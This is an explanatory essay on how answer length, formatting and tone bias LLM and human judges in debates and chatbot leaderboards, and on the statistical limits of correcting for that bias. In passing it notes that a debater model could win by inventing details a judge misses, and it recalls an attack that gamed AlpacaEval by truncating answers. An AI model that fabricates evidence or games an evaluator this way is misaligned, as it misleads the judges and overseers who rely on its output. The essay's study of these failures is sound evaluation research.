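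When a judge returns only a choice, there is no score to adjust, but length still affects how strongly that choice supports the winner's answer. With d = 0.8, g = 1.2 and the same word counts, the judge picks A 80% of the time if A is right and 45% of the time if A is wrong. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand and length is unrelated to truth, a win for A makes A's answer 64% likely to be correct, while a win for B makes B's answer 74% likely to be correct. B's win is stronger evidence because the judge favors longer arguments and B's is the shorter one.

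### The argument for asking about equal length

The case for adjusting a verdict in this way rests on four premises:

1. A verdict is useful to the extent that it depends on merit.
2. Of two arguments with equal merit, this judge is more likely to choose the longer.
3. Length is no part of merit.
4. The regression correctly estimates how much length alone adds to the log-odds.

If all four hold, the verdict the judge would give at equal length should be a better guide to the correct answer than the one it actually gave.

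The premise most open to challenge behind adjusting a verdict for length is that length is no part of an argument's merit. Few people would dispute that a verdict should depend on merit. Experiments can test whether a particular judge prefers longer arguments, and whether a regression can measure that preference depends on the data.

Suppose A wrote 300 words to answer three objections, while B wrote 100 to answer one. If A's replies are sound, the extra 200 words removed two reasons to doubt its answer, and a judge was right to give A credit for them. Subtracting 0.6 for length takes away some of that credit.

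Equal length is also ambiguous here. A could drop two of its replies, which would weaken its case, or condense all three into 100 words, which might not weaken it. B could pad its argument to 300 words and gain nothing, or use the space to answer two more objections and gain a good deal. The regression gives 55% in every case because it contains only the word counts.

The problem is worse in debates than on chatbot leaderboards because debaters reply to each other. If debater B raises three objections, even feeble ones, debater A may need three replies. An adjustment for length would then penalise A for answering the objections, which gives B an advantage for raising them.

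Evidence from model judges also suggests that the effect of length depends on what the extra words contain. Soumik's padding tests found that Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred shorter answers. Soumik also cut answers short, so that the longer version was the complete one, and all the judges, including Claude, then chose the complete version between 88% and 100% of the time. A single coefficient for word count can't describe a judge like Claude, because extra words count against an answer if they are filler and in its favour if they complete it.

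The same difficulty affects the wordier arguments in the study by Liu and colleagues. In their sample argument, the evidence against a man named Daniel is muddy footprints, and the wordier version adds that the latch on the rear gate was broken and that someone saw Daniel near it. Such additions moved people's choices an estimated 11.1 percentage points towards the longer side, though the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. Calling that whole shift length bias would mean giving the broken latch no weight. But the researchers added reasons to the case against an innocent suspect as often as to the case against the culprit, so having more reasons did not by itself make a case more likely to be right.

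A much more plausible version of the premise is that length adds nothing to merit once the content is fixed, but this version supports a smaller subtraction. If 0.4 of the 0.6 subtracted in the example reflects A's two further replies and only 0.2 reflects extra length alone, the adjusted log-odds should be 0.6, and A's chance should be 65%, not 55%.

### Confounders and mediators

In causal statistics, the two views of length treat it as either a confounder or a mediator. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure (the supposed cause under study) and the outcome. Age makes both Alzheimer's disease and death more likely, so comparing death rates between people with and without the disease partly compares old people with young ones. Adjusting for a confounder removes this kind of distortion. A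 mediator lies on the path from exposure to outcome, as diet may lie between poverty and heart disease, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect itself.

Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator in AlpacaEval because the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which affects the judge's verdict. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang treat length as a confounder in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena's account of style control, and add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". For ratings, "mediator" is the better word, because the length of an answer can't affect which model wrote it. The arithmetic is much the same under either name, but the interpretation changes. An adjusted rating describes how a model would do if its answers had to match its rivals' in length, not how good its usual answers are.

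In a single debate, the exposure of interest is the merit of A's case, and length is a mediator to the extent that having more to say makes A write more. To estimate g, the analyst instead treats length as the exposure, and merit is then a confounder because an argument's content affects both its word count and the verdict. Schuler and colleagues stress that analysts generally can't tell from statistical analysis which role a variable plays. They have to decide from knowledge of how the data arose, which here means knowing why one debater wrote more.

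### When adjustment removes substance

Overadjustment is adjustment that increases bias. Controlling for a mediator can make an effect look smaller than it is. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. In the paper's simulation, education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. More education raises the risk by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking increases this estimate to 13 points, because it removes the only route by which education lowers the risk.

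A debate has the same structure if a debater with a strong case can argue briefly and the judge likes length. Merit then helps the debater directly but also leads to a shorter argument, which the judge likes less, so adjusting for length makes merit look more influential. If a strong case instead gives the debater more to say, adjusting makes merit look less influential. Smit and colleagues point out that a result counts as overadjusted only relative to a particular estimand. An analyst who wants to know what the judge would say at equal length should remove the length effect in both cases, but one who wants to know which answer is right should remove it only if that makes the verdicts more accurate.

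That depends on which side tends to write more. In another example with two copies of a model, d = 0.8 and g = 1.2, and one side always writes three times as much as the other.

| Which side writes more | Judge's accuracy before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct side | 80% | 69% |
| The correct side half the time | 68% | 69% |
| Always the wrong side | 55% | 69% |

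In the first row, the judge's bias towards length happens to favour the truth, so correcting it makes the judge less accurate. In the middle row, length is unrelated to truth, yet controlling for it raises the estimated advantage of truth from log-odds of about 0.74, equivalent to 68% accuracy, to 0.80. Smit and colleagues note that measures based on odds generally behave this way. A change in a coefficient after adjustment therefore doesn't prove that length had been distorting it.

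Xu and colleagues found gains and losses of this kind in real data. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better. After correcting for length, the ranking recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, includes pairs built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. On one such subset, correcting for length and format raised agreement with the human choices from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues used the human choices to help fit that correction, but an analyst wouldn't have such choices in a debate over an open question.

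### What a controlled direct effect assumes

The quantity that Dubois and colleagues had in mind is a controlled direct effect, the effect of an exposure when something fixes the mediator at a chosen value m. With E for the average over a population, it is

CDE(m) = E[Y_1m] − E[Y_0m]

where Y_1m is the outcome with the exposure present and the mediator at m, and Y_0m is the outcome without the exposure and with the mediator still at m. Schuler and colleagues illustrate it with a campaign to prevent childhood burns that works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. If a new law caps heaters at 120°F, the controlled direct effect is what the campaign still achieves under the law. They consider the quantity useful mainly when some real or imagined intervention would fix the mediator. In a debate, a rule requiring arguments of exactly m words would do that.

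A controlled direct effect can make sense whether or not the variable held fixed is a mediator, as *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out, so the disagreement over what to call length doesn't make the equal-length question meaningless. The question doesn't require an average either, since *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines the effect for a single unit as well as for a population. A single debate calls for the single-unit version, but a regression gives an average g, and the judge may have cared more or less about length in that debate.

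Estimating the effect from ordinary data requires strong assumptions. According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, the analyst must have dealt with any confounding between exposure and outcome and between mediator and outcome. When the exposure is which debater argues, randomly assigning debaters to sides helps with the first kind of confounding but not the second, because the number of objections a debater answers affects both the length of the argument and the verdict.

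A debater with a better case can answer more objections, so the number answered is partly a result of merit. Adding that number to the regression would therefore remove some of the merit that the verdict should reflect. Schuler and colleagues call such a variable a post-treatment confounder and warn that ordinary regression adjustment for it biases the direct effect.

"Equal length" also doesn't specify which length. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if the exposure and the mediator interact, the controlled direct effect differs at each level of the mediator. A might lose at 100 words each, with room for only one reply, and win at 300. The regression above has no interaction term, so its estimate is the same at both lengths.

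### Adjusted verdicts as a sensitivity check

A defender of adjustment can accept all this and still use the calculation to show how much A's win depends on length, even if 55% is not the right verdict. In the example, the verdict flips when g exceeds 1.6, because 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A judge with that coefficient would choose the longer of two equally good arguments 69% of the time if it were three times as long as the other. A's win is fairly safe from the length objection if that bias seems far too strong for this judge, but if it seems plausible, the debate hasn't settled the question.

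Adjusting for length can be a useful test even when length partly reflects substance. If the adjustment also removes some of the longer side's merit and that side still wins, its win is more convincing. A flipped verdict is harder to interpret, because the adjustment may have removed either a bias or a good argument. It justifies rereading the arguments but doesn't establish that the shorter side won.

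*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) treats a length adjustment in much this way. The researchers suppressed a direction in the internal activity of Gemma, an open model, that they associated with empathy. GPT-4o's scores for cognitive empathy in the model's replies fell by 0.40 points. But GPT-4o also scored longer replies higher, by 0.0067 points per word, and once the regression held length and prompt constant, the drop shrank to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores from a separate classifier that did not reward length still fell after the same adjustment, so the researchers based their conclusion on the classifier and treated GPT-4o's larger drop as partly a length effect. In a debate, a second judge that does not favor length could serve the same purpose as the classifier, or B could have another round to answer the objections it had skipped.

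## When comparisons can separate style from merit

Every calculation so far has needed a value for g, the effect of length on the judge's log-odds. Xu and colleagues prove that under a common way of setting up the regression, no number of verdicts can determine g. The style coefficient is not identified in that setup, meaning different values would fit even unlimited data equally well.

### Two explanations of the same verdicts

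Suppose an analyst wants to rank a set of arguments and gives each one its own quality q, the model's stand-in for merit. Each argument also has a fixed style value x, which is 1 if the argument is verbose and 0 if it is terse. The model is

log-odds(a beats b) = q_a − q_b + g(x_a − x_b) + k

where k is the advantage of coming first. Position aside, an argument's success depends on its apparent strength, q + g·x. Take a verbose argument with an apparent strength of 1.5 and a terse one with 1.0.

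| Style effect g | Quality of the verbose argument | Quality of the terse argument | Better argument | Chance that the verbose one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Verbose | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither | 62% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Terse | 62% |

The two arguments swap places between the first and last rows, but the predicted verdict is the same in all three rows. The analyst therefore can't use the fact that a judge picks the verbose argument 62% of the time to choose between them.

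The proof extends this to any number of arguments. Pick any number δ, add δ·x to every quality and subtract δ from the style coefficient. The log-odds become

(q_a + δx_a) − (q_b + δx_b) + (g − δ)(x_a − x_b) + k

and the δ terms cancel, which leaves the original expression. This works for every pair, so it makes no difference which arguments the judge compares or how often. The position effect k escapes the problem because an argument can come first in one reading and second in the next, while its length stays the same.

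Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known this kind of result. Yan states the general condition for a Bradley-Terry model with extra features and gives the difference between two fixed attributes as a simple example where that condition fails. Xu and colleagues add the observation that people correct LLM judges with this model and report the output as if they had measured the bias.

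The proof does not apply exactly to Arena's length feature, which divides the difference in length by the sum. For texts of similar length, though, that ratio is very close to half the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths, which is again a difference between fixed attributes. If each argument had its own quality, any information about g would come from the slight curve in a formula the analyst chose.

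### The check on real judges

Xu and colleagues checked the result on verdicts from four open-weight judge models. They wrote short texts about the Moon by combining true and false statements, and made a terse and a verbose version of each. Pools ranged from 16 to 80 texts. The judges compared every pair in both orders, which came to 240 comparisons for a pool of 16 and 6,320 for a pool of 80.

The test uses the likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed verdicts. The researchers fixed the style coefficient at one value, chose the qualities that fitted best, and recorded the logarithm of the likelihood. They repeated this for other values within 1 of their estimate. If the verdicts contained information about the coefficient, some values would fit worse than others. The unit of difference is the nat, and a difference of one nat means the verdicts are about 2.7 times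 as probable under one value as under another.

In all 48 pools, the difference in fit was 0.0000 nats. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about the coefficient. The proof left little room for any other result, but the test does show that the problem isn't just a shortage of data. The test is also easy to get wrong: an earlier version shifted the coefficient without refitting the qualities, which made the fit much worse and could be mistaken for evidence about the coefficient.

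### What a prior does

Software that fits this model still returns a single number for the style coefficient, because analysts usually add a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the verdicts. Xu and colleagues use a prior that pulls all the qualities towards a common value and pulls the style coefficient weakly towards zero. Given the apparent strengths, the estimate is

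g = λN·Cov(s, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where s is apparent strength, N is the number of texts, λ is how strongly the prior pulls the qualities together, and τ is how large a style effect it allows. Cov and Var are the covariance and the variance across the texts. When τ is large, the estimate is simply the slope of a line drawn through apparent strength against style. For verbose and terse texts, that slope is the average apparent strength of the verbose ones minus the average for the terse ones.

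In the two-argument example that difference is 0.5, so the fit attributes the verbose argument's whole lead to its verbosity and rates the two as equal. With the settings Xu and colleagues use (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the estimate is 0.42 and the verbose argument stays ahead by 0.08. This split follows from the assumption that quality and verbosity are uncorrelated, which means any advantage verbose texts have on average must be bias. The verdicts themselves don't favour this split over other splits.

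Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) make the same assumption a strict rule in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*. They require the part of each competitor's strength that its features don't explain to be uncorrelated with those features. This gives the model a unique solution and a sound definition of what the features leave unexplained. But calling that remainder merit would be a mistake, because if long arguments really are better, the rule attributes their advantage to length.

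Xu and colleagues tried a more elaborate prior, learning τ from the verdicts, but found no consistent improvement. They also tried a cruder method that fits the ordinary model, regresses apparent strength on verbosity, and keeps the residuals. As expected from the formula, it recovered the best texts as often as the full model did (85% of them, averaged over five biased judges).

### When the assumption helps

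Suppose a judge's bias towards verbose texts is b, and the verbose texts are also better by m on average. Without a correction, the ranking overrates verbose texts by b. The correction subtracts about b + m, so the ranking then underrates them by m. On this rough account, correcting is worthwhile only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bias.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues show the same pattern. They varied the correlation between quality and verbosity and counted how many of the best texts each method recovered. The benefit of correcting fell steadily as the correlation rose, and eventually correcting did harm. The correlation at which harm began was 0.22 when the judge's true bias was 0.5 in log-odds, and 0.60 when the bias was 3. It also rose from 0.22 with a pool of 15 texts to 0.52 with 60, but barely depended on the priors. Xu and colleagues warn against using any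 of these figures as a threshold for a new task.

Correlations between 0.22 and 0.60 are ordinary, and an analyst can't calculate the correlation between length and quality from the verdicts without knowing the qualities. Finding out whether a correction helps therefore requires some trusted labels. Correction can also do harm when the judge is unbiased. With a simulated unbiased judge, 79% of the best texts were recovered after correction, down from 86% without it, presumably because the better texts in a small pool are sometimes more verbose by chance.

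### Why leaderboards escape the proof

Leaderboards rate each chatbot rather than each answer, and a chatbot's answers vary in length. In the earlier example, an extra 200 words raised a chatbot's log-odds of winning from −0.62 to 0. If the analyst sets the length effect to zero, the rating gap has to be −0.62 when the answers are equally long and 0 when the chatbot's answer is longer. A single rating gap can't be both, so the verdicts fit one value of the length effect better than any other.

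The regression relies on a different assumption, that a chatbot's longer answers are not also its better ones. If merit rises by s with each extra unit of length, the regression estimates g + s instead of g. The truncation attack on AlpacaEval violated this assumption by design. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extends Arena's earlier warning about length to emotional tone, since a warmer answer may also be a better one.

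### Whether the assumption holds for debaters

A debate regression can use the same method if each debater has one rating across many debates. This assumes that a debater's case is no better in debates where the debater writes more.

A fixed incentive to write at length would make it more plausible that length has little to do with merit. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and gave them a word limit. If a debater can predict that the judge favors longer arguments, it has reason to use the whole allowance whether its case is strong or weak. But then both sides write about the same amount, and the regression has very little variation in length from which to estimate g.

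When lengths do vary, the reasons often involve content, such as how many objections a debater has to answer. The same instructions also told debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, which takes more words when there are more flaws. Where the correct answers are known, the d·t term in the regression accounts for the average advantage of being right, but not for how that advantage can vary between debates because some correct answers are easier to support than others.

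*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It measured what changed when several language models were asked to improve written arguments. On average, the models shortened student essays by between 5% and 37%, depending on the collection, but lengthened very short arguments by about 40%, apparently by adding detail. These were older models rewriting monologues, but arguments in debates are often capped at about 150 words, which is closer to the very short texts than to the essays. If debaters improve short arguments in the same way, their longer arguments will tend to be their better ones, and the regression will overstate the effect of length.

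The problem is worse when a model debates a copy of itself. The ratings cancel, so the regression can estimate the effect of length only from debates where one copy happened to write more than the other. For a single debate, the original proof applies in full, because each argument has its own merit and one fixed length. Having the judge read the same transcript a thousand times would measure the total log-odds very precisely without showing how much of it came from length. Estimating that share requires other debates or changes to the arguments.

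### Paired rendering

In paired rendering, the experimenter presents the same content in a terse and a verbose version and assigns both the same quality term. When the judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel, and the log-odds reduce to g + k if the verbose version comes first. Reversing the order removes k and leaves g.

The Moon texts made it possible to separate style from merit because the two versions of each text had the same quality by construction. Each text had six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The verbose version added an empty clause to every statement, which left that number unchanged. Xu and colleagues could therefore analyse the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for every text and once with a shared quality for each pair. The evidence figures below are the differences in fit, in nats, between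 the best and worst values of the style coefficient in the range they tested.

| Contents in the pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 240 | 870 | 2,450 | 6,320 |
| Evidence with separate qualities | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Evidence with shared qualities | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Even 10.8 nats is a lot of evidence, since it makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable under the best value as under the worst. Both analyses use the same verdicts, so all of this evidence depends on knowing that the two versions have the same content.

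A prior can still affect the estimate, but the effect shrinks as data accumulate, and the analyst can avoid most of it by choosing a weak prior. With 40 contents, the estimate under a weak prior was on average within 0.09 of its value with no prior. A prior that pulled the qualities together much more strongly moved it by 0.66.

The method assumes that verbosity has the same effect regardless of how else the texts differ. But a judge comparing two texts with identical content has little else to distinguish them by, and may give verbosity more weight than it would if one text were clearly better. Position bias also matters most when the texts are close in quality.

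### Paired rendering for debates

Debaters defend opposing answers, so a debate between two versions of the same argument wouldn't make sense. Instead, the experimenter can write a short and a long version of each side's argument and combine them into four transcripts. The hypothetical example below uses the earlier debate, in which A wrote 300 words to answer three objections and B wrote 100 to answer one. A rewriter condenses A's argument to 100 words, keeping all three replies, and expands B's to 300 without adding any. The judge reads each transcript in both orders, and each log-odds value is the average of the two readings.

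| A's words | B's words | Length difference z | Log-odds for A | Chance for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 100 | 300 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

From the first row to the last, z falls by 1 and the log-odds fall by 0.4, so g is 0.4 in this debate. The regression's estimate of 1.2 was three times as large because, across ordinary debates, longer arguments also tended to contain more replies. The two middle rows give the verdict at equal length without needing a coefficient. If those two rows had disagreed, the analyst would have had to choose the length at which to compare the arguments.

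This takes eight readings per debate instead of the usual two, so an experimenter might do it for a sample of debates and apply the average g to the rest. The rewriting is harder than it was for the Moon texts because it must keep quotations word for word, along with any phrase in A's first speech that B attacks in B's second speech.

### Whether an argument can grow without gaining content

Paired rendering separates style from merit only to the extent that the two versions have the same content. The Moon texts meet this condition because their quality is a simple count, but real arguments have no measure of quality that is as easy to check.

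Human checks suggest that rewriting an argument in a different style usually preserves its substance, but not always. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, had a language model rewrite scientific ideas in several styles and asked two annotators to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. The annotators judged that 92.5% of the verbose versions kept the scientific substance and 90.0% were equal in quality to the originals. For plain paraphrases the figures were 97.5% and 95.0%, so part of the loss comes from rewriting of any kind. The verbose versions added detail, which may be harmless in a research proposal, but in a debate about who committed a crime, an added detail can be new evidence.

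Rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score single answers and guide the training of chatbots. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel. It also corrected the many typing errors in one review, which raised that review's score from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the gain to the first letter. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. The spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed that the first letter had no effect.

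With this double rewriting, length affected several leading reward models much less than it had appeared to in simple comparisons of long and short answers. Much of the apparent length bias had come from other qualities that long answers tended to have, and the same worry applies to debaters.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature under study. Corrected spelling fits these conditions well, but added content doesn't, because a model that lengthens an argument may supply a new reason and a model that shortens it may drop one. The longer version has more reasons whichever way the rewriting went, so comparing two rewrites doesn't cancel the difference. To catch this, someone has to list the claims in both versions and discard pairs whose claims differ.

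With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding elaboration and adding obvious filler would give style coefficients with opposite signs, so an experimenter should lengthen arguments the way the debaters do. This is difficult when debaters write more mostly by giving more reasons, because a rewriter who has to keep the content fixed can't add reasons.

Even when the content matches, a good judge might prefer one version, since a longer explanation can be easier to follow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore collects human preferences on 100 controlled pairs for each feature it studies. It treats the rate at which people chose the version with more of the feature, rather than 50%, as roughly the right target for a model. For a debate judge, this would mean subtracting only the part of the length effect that exceeds the human one. However, length also sways people, so a preference they share with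 the judge may itself be a bias.

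## Length, formatting and vocabulary as measurable features

Paired rendering shows the effect of a style feature directly, but most analysts have only ordinary texts and the verdicts on them. They have to choose features that software can count and use regression to estimate each one's effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 French-language votes about 116 models from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. The voters were people, so the size of each effect may differ for a model judge. But separating the effects is much the same problem for either kind of judge, because long answers tend to contain more bold type and more lists.

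### How to count a feature

The study used thirteen features. Five are counts of formatting (headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji), which software finds by searching for the symbols that produce them. The sixth is length, measured in tokens. The other seven are three readability formulas, two measures of sentence length and two of vocabulary variety.

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because a long text has to reuse words such as "the" and "of". A 50-word paragraph with 40 different words scores 0.8, while a 500-word essay by the same writer might have 250 different words and score 0.5. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this problem by calculating the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on, and averaging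 the results. In the Compar:IA data, MATTR's correlation with length is only 0.05.

The choice between these two measures changes the direction of the association. In the full regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in the simple ratio went with 26.3% lower odds of winning, while a one-standard-deviation increase in MATTR went with 16.8% higher odds. The first figure can't be separated from the effect of length, so it doesn't show that voters dislike a varied vocabulary.

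Raw counts can similarly mislead because longer arguments contain more of every kind of word. *Winning Arguments* (2016), a study of good-faith online discussions, found that persuasive arguments contained more positive words than unpersuasive ones. As a share of all words, however, persuasive opening arguments had fewer positive words.

### Why the estimates shrink

The table shows how much the odds of winning, p/(1 − p), rise with each extra standard deviation of difference between two answers. A 27% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%.

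| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

All three columns control for which models wrote the answers. The last column covers fewer votes (127,092) because some answers lacked a language measurement. A regression on the same votes with only the formatting features gives an estimate of 20.4% for bold, so the fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

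The cause is collinearity, which means that the features rise and fall together. Bold fitted alone gets some of the credit for headers, lists and length, just as lists did for length on Arena. With two features measured in standard deviations and a correlation of r between them, the estimate for the first when fitted alone is roughly

g₁ + r·g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the coefficients the two features would have if fitted together. Suppose bold is worth 0.10 in log-odds, length is worth 0.15, and r is 0.6. Fitted alone, bold would seem to be worth 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.19. In terms of odds, that is 21% with length left out and 11% with length included, which is close to the real figures for bold.

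As r approaches 1, the two features become indistinguishable, and the votes determine only the sum of their effects. The separate estimates lose precision well before that point, and a correlation of 0.9 makes each margin of error about 2.3 times as wide as it would be for unrelated features. Compar:IA has enough votes to keep the estimates usable, with a 95% interval for bold of 8.8% to 13.6% in the full regression. With a hundredth of the votes, which would still be a large debate experiment, the interval would be about ten times as wide, from roughly −11% to +38%.

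Collinearity affects the estimate of the formatting features' combined effect less than the estimates of their separate effects. If an answer is one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold, headers and lists, multiplying the three separately fitted figures gives it 81% better odds, but this counts the shared part more than once. The regression with all the formatting features gives 38%. This combined estimate is more dependable than the separate ones, and it is enough for adjusting texts like those in the data. But debaters who write plain numbered points under a word limit produce a different mix of features, so adjusting their texts also depends on the separate estimates.

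Vocabulary variety is barely correlated with length, so its estimate of about 17% is one of the most stable in the study. The estimate fell to 12.7% with a different measure of variety and to 13.3% without capitalised words (a rough way to exclude names), but stayed clearly positive. It is less certain what the estimate reflects, because an answer that names particular mechanisms and examples uses a wider range of words than a vague one, so voters may partly be rewarding specific content.

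For length, the full regression gives only 8.3%, although length had by far the largest coefficient on Arena. The two studies scale their features differently, and here the language features, especially the simple type-token ratio, account for part of the length effect. The effect was also much larger in comparisons of shorter answers, where an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds by 44.6%, against 6.3% for longer ones. Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, raising the odds by 4.5% for shorter answers and 16.5% for longer ones. The median answer had 691 tokens, so a 150-word debate argument is well inside the shorter half, where length matters most.

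### How far the ranking moves

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th, although the models' ratings before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.985. Adjusting for all thirteen features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more.

| Model | Places moved, formatting only | Places moved, all features |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −19 | −48 |
| Mistral Small (2603) | −24 | −35 |
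| Mistral Large (2512) | −21 | −33 |
| o4-mini | +13 | +28 |
| GPT-5.3 | +18 | +43 |

The models that fell after the adjustment use a lot of formatting, and many of those that rose are more concise. The adjustment should have this effect, but that doesn't show the adjusted ranking is better. Models that format heavily also tend to have higher unadjusted ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and it is unclear from the votes whether voters reward the formatting or better models simply use more of it. The adjusted rankings also didn't agree better with capability benchmarks than the raw ones did. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

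Adjusting for style can change a model's rank a lot even if style decides few individual votes because, as on Arena, small changes in the ratings can produce large changes in rank. Adding length and the language features to the formatting regression raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to only 64.2%. The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings favoured different models in only 5.3% of the comparisons.

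### Arena's sentiment control

Emotional tone is harder to measure than bold type because no symbol marks it. In April 2025, LMArena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena then added these labels and the number of emoji to its usual four style features.

| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with tone and emoji only |
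|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Each answer gets one tone label, so the five tone features are perfectly collinear and their coefficients are meaningful only relative to one another. Voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. The coefficients for the two positive tones and the neutral one shrank by a third to a half when the regression also included length and formatting, probably because cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

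After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Oddly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time in the raw win rates. LMArena suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed by a mild answer.

Tone labels would work poorly in a debate. LMArena's instructions to Gemini describe a negative tone as "slightly dismissive, mildly critical", which fits most rebuttals, so the label would partly measure how much a debater criticised the other side's case.

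### Length and apparent substance

A word count treats all extra words alike, but in tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini rewarded elaboration and penalised obvious filler. A coefficient for raw length would average these two effects, so it could be near zero even for a judge that is very easily swayed by elaboration.

Xu and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by recording only whether a text was terse or verbose, which they knew because they had written both versions. In an ordinary debate, someone would have to judge the content to decide which clauses are empty.

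How often a judge picks the longer text is also a poor measure of bias by itself. On the ordinary pairs in LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was correct 56% of the time. On one set of pairs designed to mislead, it preferred the longer answer only 40% of the time, but this showed a bias toward length because the longer answer was correct just 13% of the time.

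Even controlled tests can mix length with substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* includes a sample answer about how regular exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The version meant to be merely wordier adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. The paper also tests jargon and vagueness, which can pass for substance. For each, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness is a particular worry in debates because a broad claim is hard for an opponent to refute.

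### Desirability and information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge's view of an answer's quality is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the judge finds the answer apart from its length, such as whether it is correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine. On this account, longer answers win comparisons mainly because they usually carry more information.

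In one experiment, GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Repeating the same answer three times added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although they contained a similar amount of information to the originals. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

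This would explain why a judge can like elaboration and dislike filler. It doesn't show that extra information should count in an argument's favor, because entropy doesn't measure whether a detail is true. A debater could increase its information mass by inventing details, and would benefit if the judge didn't notice.

Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before judging. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses reference answers written by GPT-4 in five length bands (up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000) and compares each tested answer with a reference from the same band. The table gives win rates in percent for GPT-4 under three instructions.

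| Instruction | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, raw | Judge, matched lengths | People, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

When answers are matched for length, the judge and the people agree to within about one point. But for concise answers, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate differs from people's raw choices by 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

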